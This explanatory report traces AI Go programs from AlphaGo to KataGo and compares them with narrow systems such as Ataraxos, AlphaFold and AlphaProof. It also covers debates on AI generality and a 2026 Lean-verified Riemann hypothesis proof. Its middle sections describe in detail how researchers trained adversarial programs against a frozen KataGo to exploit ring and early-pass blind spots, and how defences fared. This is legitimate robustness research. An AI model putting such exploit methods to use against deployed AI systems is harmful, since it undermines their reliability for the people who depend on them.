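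In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang says that the models were very good at tuning. An ordinary optimiser works with a fixed list of numbers, but the models could also make other changes. For example, if the training signal was too weak in one layer, a model could detect this and rewrite the code for that layer, or devise a new way to vary the training data. Given a description of a graph, Claude could run the necessary experiments, draw the graph and suggest explanations for the result.

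The models were worse at deciding what to investigate next. Jang sometimes decided after several experiments that an idea was not worth pursuing and moved to something completely different. The models seldom reassessed a line of research in this way. Jang also often had to find faults in the computing setup himself, although Claude could track down the cause once he asked the right question.

Jang's best model won 77% of its games against a recent KataGo network, a lead of about 210 Elo points. KataGo is a strong opponent. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, its latest networks had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days by 2022, compared with 513 for the original run. But a win rate also depends on how much each program searches, so it doesn't by itself show that Jang's network is better.

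Jang said that a few thousand dollars of rented computing power could now do what had once taken DeepMind a team and millions of dollars. The comparison overstates what the AI tools contributed, because DeepMind had to discover the method and Jang could read about it. According to its website, AutoGo is based on AlphaGo, with ideas from AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Jang also recommends starting with games by human experts or an existing Go program, a shortcut that AlphaGo Zero did not use. GPUs had also improved a great deal since 2017.

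Jang found that the choice of network did not matter very much, but he was choosing among good modern designs. DeepMind gained 600 Elo points from a residual design when it replaced a much older one. Jang tried hard to make a transformer beat a residual network but could not do it on his budget. His explanation is that convolutions start with the useful assumption that nearby points matter to each other, while a transformer has to learn this from data.

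Jang suspects that many of KataGo's improvements will matter less as hardware gets faster. His view is close to Sutton's, but he adds that today's researchers have limited computation and still need to judge which shortcuts are worth using.

Jang thought that stronger models might soon overcome the weaknesses he saw, and more capable ones have come out since. If a language model could choose research questions as well as run experiments, it might produce a superhuman Go program with very little human help. The general reasoning would then come from the language model, and the Go program it designed could still be as narrow as AlphaGo.

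## Where do superhuman Go programs fail, and would reasoning help?

Superhuman Go programs can lose badly in positions that an ordinary club player would handle easily. In the best-studied case, KataGo evaluates a ring of its own stones as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. A player who reasoned about the position would save the ring, but a short piece of extra code might too.

### The game Lee Sedol won

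AlphaGo had already won the 2016 match when it lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol. It was ahead until Lee wedged a stone into its position in the centre at move 78. The policy network had rated this move as very unlikely, so the search had probably spent little time on it. Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed near 70% until about move 87, when it collapsed.

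AlphaGo then played several moves that lost points and gained nothing, including threats that any professional would answer at once, and it resigned after move 180. A likely reason for these moves is that AlphaGo chose moves by its chance of winning and ignored the margin. In a lost position, nearly every move has the same low value, so a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it can score as well as a sensible move.

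Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that despite this defeat, AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" rather than only slightly better than Lee. The simpler reading is that a somewhat stronger player lost a game. A player who wins 80% of the time has about a 67% chance of losing at least one game in a five-game match. Even for a player who wins 95% of the time, the chance is 23%, so the score does little to show which reading is right.

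The way AlphaGo lost fits Yudkowsky's reading better. In the fifth game it also missed a well-known tactic early on, though it recovered and won. But human champions also overlook moves and play badly afterwards. If a program has a bug, an opponent who knows about it should be able to win the same way repeatedly. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody outside the company could test it this way, but KataGo is free to download.

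### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary's network started from random weights and learned by KataGo's method with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

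A network with random weights would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the adversary first trained against an early version that played without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the team moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The team added a written rule against early passing, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

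They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new adversary plays a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, often by capturing the stones inside, but plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and it often drops only one move before the capture.

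More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games at every level the team tried. These results are for KataGo without the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 per move and was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo.

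The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but against people it plays at a novice's level. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo that people outside the team ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

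The ring also works against programs that the adversary never trained on. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, far more than the best humans could expect to win. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used rings against several more programs.

### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's training run has included practice games that start from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which stopped winning once KataGo did even a modest search. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used 4,096 simulations a move.

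*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defences of its own. The last column of the table compares the total computation used to train each attacker with that used to train its target.

| Defence | Attack | Target's simulations | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
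| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| More positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| More positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer instead of convolutions | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

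In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input even marks the moves the rule forbids.

In February 2024 KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from these attacks to its training. By May the gift attack no longer won any games, and the December ring attack won only 3% of games with 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, and it found a larger ring that beat the new network.

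The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Each new version of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against. But the attacker trained after the final round beat it in 59% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. A fresh attacker did well only when KataGo's search was shallow, and its win rate fell from 81% at 512 simulations to 4% at 4,096.

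Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. This gives some hope for the method, because finding attacks with less computation would make many more rounds practical.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch. With heavy search, the transformer was about as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to attacks involving rings of stones. Its attacker had more training than it did, so this result is weak evidence about how little compute an attack needs. But the original adversary, which had never played a transformer before, also won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 simulations.

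An amateur can defend against every one of these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. None of the defended programs met the standard that Tseng and colleagues call human-robust, which requires that a person of ordinary skill could not step in at any point in the program's games and reliably do much better.

Published tests seem to stop with the May 2024 network. KataGo has trained a great deal since then and began to support transformers in 2026, so the current version may or may not be much harder to beat this way. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as a reason to check such programs against exact proofs.

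### Ladders

Programs also struggled earlier with ladders, which beginners can read. A ladder is a diagonal chase in which the defender's string has one liberty left at each step. The defender adds a stone to get two liberties, and the attacker fills one. The string dies if it runs into the edge or an enemy stone, but it usually escapes if it reaches a friendly stone.

A beginner reading a ladder notices after a few steps that the pattern repeats, then looks along the diagonal to see what is in the way. A tree search has to follow the ladder move by move, which may take dozens of moves. If a ladder needs 30 correct moves and the search sends 90% of its simulations down the right branch each time, only about 4% of them reach the end. With 50%, about one in a billion does.

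Networks can learn to recognise ladders, but only with difficulty. ELF OpenGo often mishandled them, and Wang and colleagues report that such mistakes occur in many programs even with thousands of simulations a move. Of the four board patterns tested in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, ladders were the hardest to detect inside the networks. They were easier to detect in the network trained by self-play than in the one trained to imitate people, and the imitation-trained network often played ladders wrongly.

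*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested this more directly. The researchers collected about 1.7 million ladders from an online server, half of which the defender could escape. They froze each trained network and added a small output, which they trained to predict whether the defender could escape, using only what the network had already computed. The results agreed with the ELF OpenGo team's experience that programs of this type struggle to recognise ladders fully.

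KataGo avoids most of the problem because, like the 2016 version of AlphaGo, it uses ordinary code to read ladders. Following a forced sequence takes no general reasoning, but a person had to notice that programs were bad at ladders and write the code.

### Would counting liberties be enough?

A similar diagnosis of the ring attack is that a player able to count liberties step by step would not fall for it. Suppose KataGo's ring has five liberties, the enemy stones inside it have three, and they share none. It is KataGo's turn. Capturing the inner stones takes three moves, and the opponent gets two moves in between, so the ring survives with three liberties left. KataGo can play elsewhere twice first and still capture in time, but if it does so a third time, it loses the ring.

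Wu suspects that KataGo's network gets this count wrong because information travels around the ring and the network can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties more than once. If it counted the five liberties twice, it would in effect allow seven moves elsewhere instead of two.

Some evidence fits the idea that KataGo's network counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues took ring positions and changed a stone or two to break the ring, leaving the liberties, the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently, though a program that counted correctly would have evaluated them nearly the same. The test shows that the ring shape affects the network's evaluation, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

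KataGo's input already includes the current liberty counts, computed by ordinary code, so the mistake must come from how the network uses them to judge who will win the race.

The search fails to correct this because the network's outputs determine which moves it explores. It applies the rules exactly and removes captured stones in every simulation, but if the network rates the ring as safe, nearly all the simulations explore other moves. The team studied six positions in which KataGo's fatal mistake came only three moves before the capture. KataGo chose wrongly in all six with 5,000 simulations, in four with 50,000, and in one with 500,000. It needed between 1 million and 2.5 million to get that last one right. Against stronger opponents, the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations a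 move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

So the diagnosis is right about a person, who counts the liberties of the group in danger. KataGo can look ahead step by step but doesn't apply that ability to the right question. General reasoning would help, but other methods might too. Programmers could write a routine that checks every large group for a lost race, much as KataGo's code already checks for ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* analyses 83 full-board problems that exact solvers have settled by searching only the part of the board that can affect the answer. Such solvers are as narrow as any Go program, but they might be too slow to run on every group at every move.

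Another position in the paper by Wang and colleagues shows a different benefit of reasoning. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them to trap a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black must connect those two at once. Otherwise, Black can connect any pair. A person can work out this rule and follow it for the rest of the game. KataGo has to search again for each connection, and it lost 40% of the games as Black when it played itself from this position.

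Reasoning would also help after a loss. A person who lost a ring in one game would watch for rings in the next. KataGo's weights stay fixed during play, so Pelrine could beat the same bot in the same way many times. But a narrow network found the weakness by trial and error, so finding it didn't require general reasoning. KataGo had been in public use for years by then, and no one was known to have exploited the weakness.

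### What causes the blind spot?

Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local test for whether a group is alive, and that this test fails for large groups. The transformer compares distant parts of the board more directly but had the same weakness, so convolutions can't be the whole cause. It also misjudged a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where there is much less to take in at once. But it had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would judge rings correctly. They note that a network combining convolutions with a transformer resisted rings better than an ordinary network, though not completely.

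Gaps in the training games explain more of the failures. Rings are very rare in normal play, and the programs improve quickly once they train on them. Self-play also does little to encourage strategies that would fail against any other opponent. During self-play training, the transformer and a small convolutional network both became stronger at Go and more vulnerable to rings.

A lack of examples does not seem to be the only reason KataGo loses to rings. It learned to handle the rings it practised on, but still lost to rings of another size or with a different group inside. People who learn to beat one kind of ring can beat them all. KataGo seems to learn many partial rules instead of the simple one that a person would use. Far more varied practice might still cover the exceptions, since KataGo's ordinary training devotes well under 1% of its games to rings.

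Limited search is part of the problem, since more search helps in almost every test, but it doesn't explain the problem well. A beginner can save the ring without examining thousands of positions, so KataGo needs millions mostly because it evaluates positions badly.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap and much more time to think. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose these conditions to give both sides roughly equal chances, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

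Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically written news brief. These are consumer cards first sold in 2020.

Shin lost the first game heavily. He had hoped to win all three, but now thought even one win would be difficult. For the second game he gave up his more aggressive approach and tried to protect his starting advantage of about 17 points. He opened with the Flying Dagger, a long, complicated corner sequence that fills a large part of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback.

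Shin wanted a smaller game and was not trying to reach positions that KataGo plays badly. The Flying Dagger used to trouble Go programs, but KataGo's developers had added many of its variations to the training. KataGo fought back in the middle of the board, and Shin said afterwards that for a while he thought he was losing. He calmed down, found the right move and won by 4.5 points.

KataGo opened the third game differently, but a fixed program can vary its openings, so this doesn't show that it had adapted to Shin. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), describes a game with no major fighting, mostly a contest for territory. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5.

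The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human was about two stones under these conditions. That is a large advantage between top players, but smaller than many people had assumed. Three games can't measure the lead precisely. Even if Shin had only a 30% chance of winning each game, he would win such a match about 22% of the time. The estimate also depends on the time limits and hardware, and KataGo would presumably have been stronger with several minutes a move or newer graphics cards.

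Shin's wins show a person using reasoning that KataGo lacked. After a single defeat, he changed his plan to suit an opponent that was better than him at fighting. The wins don't show that people have caught up with programs in even games. They also don't show whether KataGo can now handle rings, because the reports describe ordinary play with no sign of that attack.

### Are these programs still superhuman?

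A program that is superhuman under stated match conditions must win reliably, but it need not win every game, so AlphaGo still qualifies despite losing one game to Lee, as does KataGo despite losing with a two-stone handicap. The best programs clearly meet the definition against champions who play ordinary Go on even terms.

KataGo in 2022 did not meet the definition of superhuman against opponents who knew about the ring attack. Pelrine beat it reliably without a computer's help, under the same conditions in which it beat everyone else, and a champion who learned the attack could presumably have done the same. The definition still works, but the match conditions have to specify how much the human knows about the program. Lee had seen almost none of AlphaGo's games when he prepared to play it, and he certainly could not train an adversarial program against a fixed copy.

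## What does AlphaGo show about other narrow superhuman systems?

AlphaGo shows that a narrow program can beat the best people at a task if the task is enough like Go. Other programs have since done very well at tasks that lack some of Go's helpful features, but each time people had to find a substitute for what was missing. The best-known AI results of 2026 were in mathematics and came from general-purpose language models, so they aren't further examples of narrow systems succeeding.

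### What Go provides

Programmers can write down the rules of Go exactly, so AlphaGo's search is never wrong about which position a move leads to. A search without exact rules has to predict what will happen, and its errors build up. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 50 steps of a sequence right about 60% of the time. At 95% a step, that falls to about 8%. MuZero learned a substitute for the rules, but it trained on games that followed the real rules, so it could compare its predictions with real results.

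The rules also make it possible to simulate games quickly, so a program can play millions of games against itself, and losing does no harm. Knowing the rules isn't always enough to build a fast simulator. Physicists know the laws that govern molecules, but calculating what a large protein will do can take longer than doing the experiment. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. If each game had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories would have needed more than 13 years.

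Every game of Go ends with a definite winner, but many tasks have only a rough measure of success, such as a grader's opinion of an essay. Suppose the grader wrongly approves one bad answer in a thousand. A program that tries 10,000 bad answers will find about ten that pass, and a stronger search will find more of the grader's mistakes.

Both players also see the whole board, so the best move depends only on the position. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that when information is hidden, the value of a decision depends on what the players would have done in other situations, because that affects what each can infer about the other.

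A search that gives each position one fixed value can't represent bluffing, for example, because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. Suppose a player advances an unidentified piece, and the opponent gains 1 point by attacking it if it is weak but loses 2 if it is strong. The opponent gains on average by attacking only if more than two-thirds of the pieces the player advances this way are weak. So against an opponent who knows the player's habits, advancing a weak piece is a good move if the player seldom does it and a bad one if the player does it constantly, even when the board looks the same.

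Finally, Go has a fixed set of moves. A player can choose one of 361 points or pass, so AlphaGo Zero's network has one output for each option. A program that writes proofs can't list every possible step. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are almost 10^94 possible steps that are 20 tokens long, so the program has to generate its own candidates. Outside games and mathematics, the options can also change along the way. For example, a negotiator can walk out or bring in a third party, but a program that picks from a fixed list can't consider either option unless someone included it.

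### Stratego and hidden pieces

Stratego keeps most of these features but hides a great deal of information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player can see where the opposing pieces stand but learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. The best methods for poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they work for Texas hold'em, with its 1,326 possible hands, but not for Stratego.

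Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a program that searches anyway. One network suggests moves and predicts the result, much like AlphaGo Zero's. A second, called the belief network, estimates what the hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following.

1. The belief network generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, given everything the player has seen.
2. The program plays out candidate moves in each arrangement and estimates how good the resulting positions are.
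3. It treats these estimates as if they came from training and makes one more update to its policy, for this decision only. It then picks a move from the updated policy.

The last step is a small amount of learning during the game, but nothing carries over to the next move, and people wrote the update rule.

Self-play was also harder to get right than in Go. When information is hidden, a program playing against itself tends to cycle between strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. Sokota and colleagues dealt with this by coordinating the size of each update with the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme policies. Both were large early in training and small later on.

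Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player ever, losing one and drawing four. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. That makes the result more convincing than a short match would be, although a single person is a weaker test than the trained adversary that found KataGo's blind spot.

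According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos trained on 163 million games. That is about 33 times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, but Ataraxos, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not search before every training move. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, trained on about 34 times as many games as Ataraxos, did not search at all, and remained weaker than the best humans. The main training took a week on 16 GPUs, and the belief network took another four days on four GPUs.

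Ataraxos shows that a narrow program can do without full information, but it relies even more heavily on the other features of Go. The belief network can learn only because self-play records what the hidden pieces were. The team also wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for three other games, including the cooperative card game Hanabi, and conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". That condition excludes most of their real-world examples of hidden information, such as financial markets, military conflict and negotiation, unless somebody can simulate how the people involved will behave.

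### Proteins and proofs

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It has no opponent, no fast simulator and no tree search. The version that succeeded in 2020 learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. An earlier version of the network also predicted the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, and the team added the most confident predictions to the training data. This is the closest AlphaFold came to self-play, but no independent check confirmed that those predictions were correct, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won.

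So a large store of correct answers can replace a simulator. But somebody has to produce the answers first, and the program does worse where there is little data. AlphaFold compares each protein with related ones, and its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 of them.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, is closer to AlphaGo. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A network suggests steps and a tree search tests them. Lean serves as both the rules and the referee, working out what remains to be proved after each step and accepting a finished proof only if it is valid. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth, for a combined silver-medal score. *Nature* published the paper in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the organisation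 that develops Lean.

A proof has no opponent, so AlphaProof needed another source of practice at the right level. A language model translated ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, which gave AlphaProof millions of problems to practise on. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of the problem it was trying to solve and trained on them before trying again. AlphaGo did no such training during a match. This is similar to how a student who is stuck might work through simpler versions of a question, although people decided in advance that AlphaProof should practise this way.

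| System | How it works out consequences | What counts as success | Hidden information | Choice of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Exact rules | Winning the game | None | Fixed list |
| Ataraxos | Exact rules in a fast simulator | Winning the game | A network estimates it | Fixed list |
| AlphaFold | It doesn't; it learns from known structures | Matching experiments | Not a game | No moves |
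| AlphaProof | Lean | Lean accepts the proof | None | A network writes them |

All of these systems have a clear standard of success. People have found ways to handle hidden information, an open set of moves and even the absence of a simulator, but every program in the table trained on results that were right or very nearly right.

### Will narrow systems keep winning?

In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that AI systems had solved several grand challenges with much less generality than people had expected. His examples were chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. He expected this trend to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

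Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how far the trend would go. He was comfortable with the idea that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before AI became powerful enough to destroy the world, but less comfortable with the idea that one might by then design nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He considered these different orders of problem, and thought it was no coincidence that the harder one was also the one that could change the world.

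Ngo's list is weaker evidence for his prediction than its length suggests, because success is easier to measure on grand challenges than in much ordinary work. Researchers choose grand challenges partly for that reason, and a clear measure of success is one of the features that helped AlphaGo. Chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota all have winners, and protein folding has experimental measurements. Nobody set running a school well as a grand challenge, because people wouldn't agree on whether a program had done it.

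Yudkowsky's example also fits this explanation. A computer can check a proof, but a design for nanomachinery has to work in the physical world, where testing is slow and a simulation may leave out whatever makes the design fail. Designing a new kind of machine might also require much broader knowledge than proving a theorem, and AlphaGo offers no evidence about that.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

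Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had earlier debated for years whether one AI system might suddenly overtake the rest of the world in ability, which they called "foom". Hanson thought that progress would depend on a great deal of accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this view. It discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and became superhuman in three days with a simpler design. Go programs had progressed from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program improving its own design.

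He acknowledged that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he argued that even such a system could provide evidence about how fast abilities can grow.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. People already had superhuman methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and none of them had brought AI close to the breadth of human ability. Most software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He considered success at a single game weak evidence about how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as wide as the economy, which was the question that mattered for their debate.

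Both of them had a point. AlphaGo Zero shows that human knowledge of a subject may do little to slow a program's progress when the program can generate its own experience. But Yudkowsky overstated how simple the program was when he described it as "built entirely out of neural nets", because it also relied heavily on the hand-written search. The three days of training also depended on Go's perfect simulator, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly a program would learn a subject that requires experiments.

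Yudkowsky anticipated this last objection, suggesting that a defender of Hanson's view could say the world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast a program thinks. But he wanted people to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it, because the world's safety might depend on it.

### How AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 one of these predictions apparently came true. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians already knew that all the important zeros lie within 1/2 of a particular line. The hypothesis places them exactly on the line, which gives the tightest estimate of how many primes lie below a given size. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that AI had already reduced the distance to 3/8.

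Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. Claude is a general-purpose language model that people use for programming, writing and many other things, not a narrow system like AlphaGo.

Alpöge did more than type in the question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he describes combining two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guiding Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

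He gives one example of what Claude contributed. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a related hypothesis about different mathematical objects, using a function with repeated zeros. Derivatives can detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof instead uses a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

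To choose the length of the chain, Claude had to see that an old method could work in a new setting and replace the part that didn't carry over, rather than pick a move from a list. This looks like general reasoning by this report's definition, although one example can't show how reliably Claude does it.

Lean did the checking. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four requirements.

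- The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean.
- The code must compile. Dozens of people confirmed that it does.
- It must prove that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof must be valid. Several checkers confirmed this, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

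*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and that one independent checker went through the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Alpöge and Claude had taken months to find the proof. Mathematics suits AI so well because proofs are much easier to check than to find, but Lean gives less help during the search than a Go simulator does, because it can confirm that a step is valid without showing whether the step helps complete the proof.

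Nobody has a readable version of the proof. Alpöge first said that the text ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. The proof is a little like AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which people accepted as good before they understood why, although the move was only very likely to be good and the proof is certain to be correct.

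### Did the mathematician do the reasoning?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He says that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for several months, and that artificial general intelligence would not have needed such a guide. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) agrees that this result seems to have required the human's expertise, but says that other recent AI results did not.

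Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show what Claude can do alone, but it doesn't follow that Alpöge did all the general reasoning. Mathematicians often need collaborators, and Alpöge credits Claude with many of the surprising ideas. AlphaGo's designers did their reasoning before the match, whereas Alpöge and Claude both worked on the unsolved part of the problem.

Anthropic had a clearer example, from August, of Claude working without a mathematician directing each step. Staff had asked it to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but proved a different result about the zeros, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* identifies the system as an unreleased research version of Claude and notes that the result brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer.

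One copy of Claude organised the work and gave instructions to other copies. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the record of one of these sub-agents, which worked for about three and a half hours and used software tools 53 times without going online. The organising copy told it to develop a particular idea for limiting where the zeros could be. The sub-agent found that the idea did not work, then reached its result by using the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work, and another employee checked it in Lean with Claude.

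AlphaGo's search can't change direction in this way. It can abandon one move for another, but it can't detect that it is solving the wrong problem. The sub-agent changed direction without a person telling it to, though one successful record doesn't show how many others went wrong.

Another project that August shows how much structure can surround a general model. A small team at Anthropic had Claude write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Many copies of Claude worked in parallel for eleven days, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People wrote the software that coordinated the copies and occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The software did some of what AlphaGo's hand-written search does, such as organising many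 attempts. But it used a broad model to decide what to prove next, while AlphaGo's search uses networks that can only judge Go positions.

OpenAI's results needed less guidance. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May, and that OpenAI released 706 significant results in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 for the October release and notes that most of the results came from a single prompt. This weakens the idea that current AI needs an expert's guidance to do original mathematics, although some problems evidently still benefited from it.

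### What 2026 means for the older arguments

Ngo was right that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems, but it is less clear that this continued the trend he described. A system built only for mathematics, like AlphaProof, could in principle have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the one that did can also write software and discuss poetry. It may still be less general than people in 2021 would have expected of a system that could prove the hypothesis. Williams raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, Ngo's trend has continued in a weaker form, with systems that can do many kinds of tasks but are much better at some than others.

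The proof is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2021 view, which included the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that AI might solve before it became dangerous. But he did not find the proof reassuring. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at improving AI. If what matters is whether a task has a reliable test, much of AI research would belong in the same category as Go.

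Forecasters were as wrong about timing as they had been about Go. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Williams also reports that skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI or people would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize. This supports Yudkowsky's view that abilities can grow very quickly in a field with good feedback.

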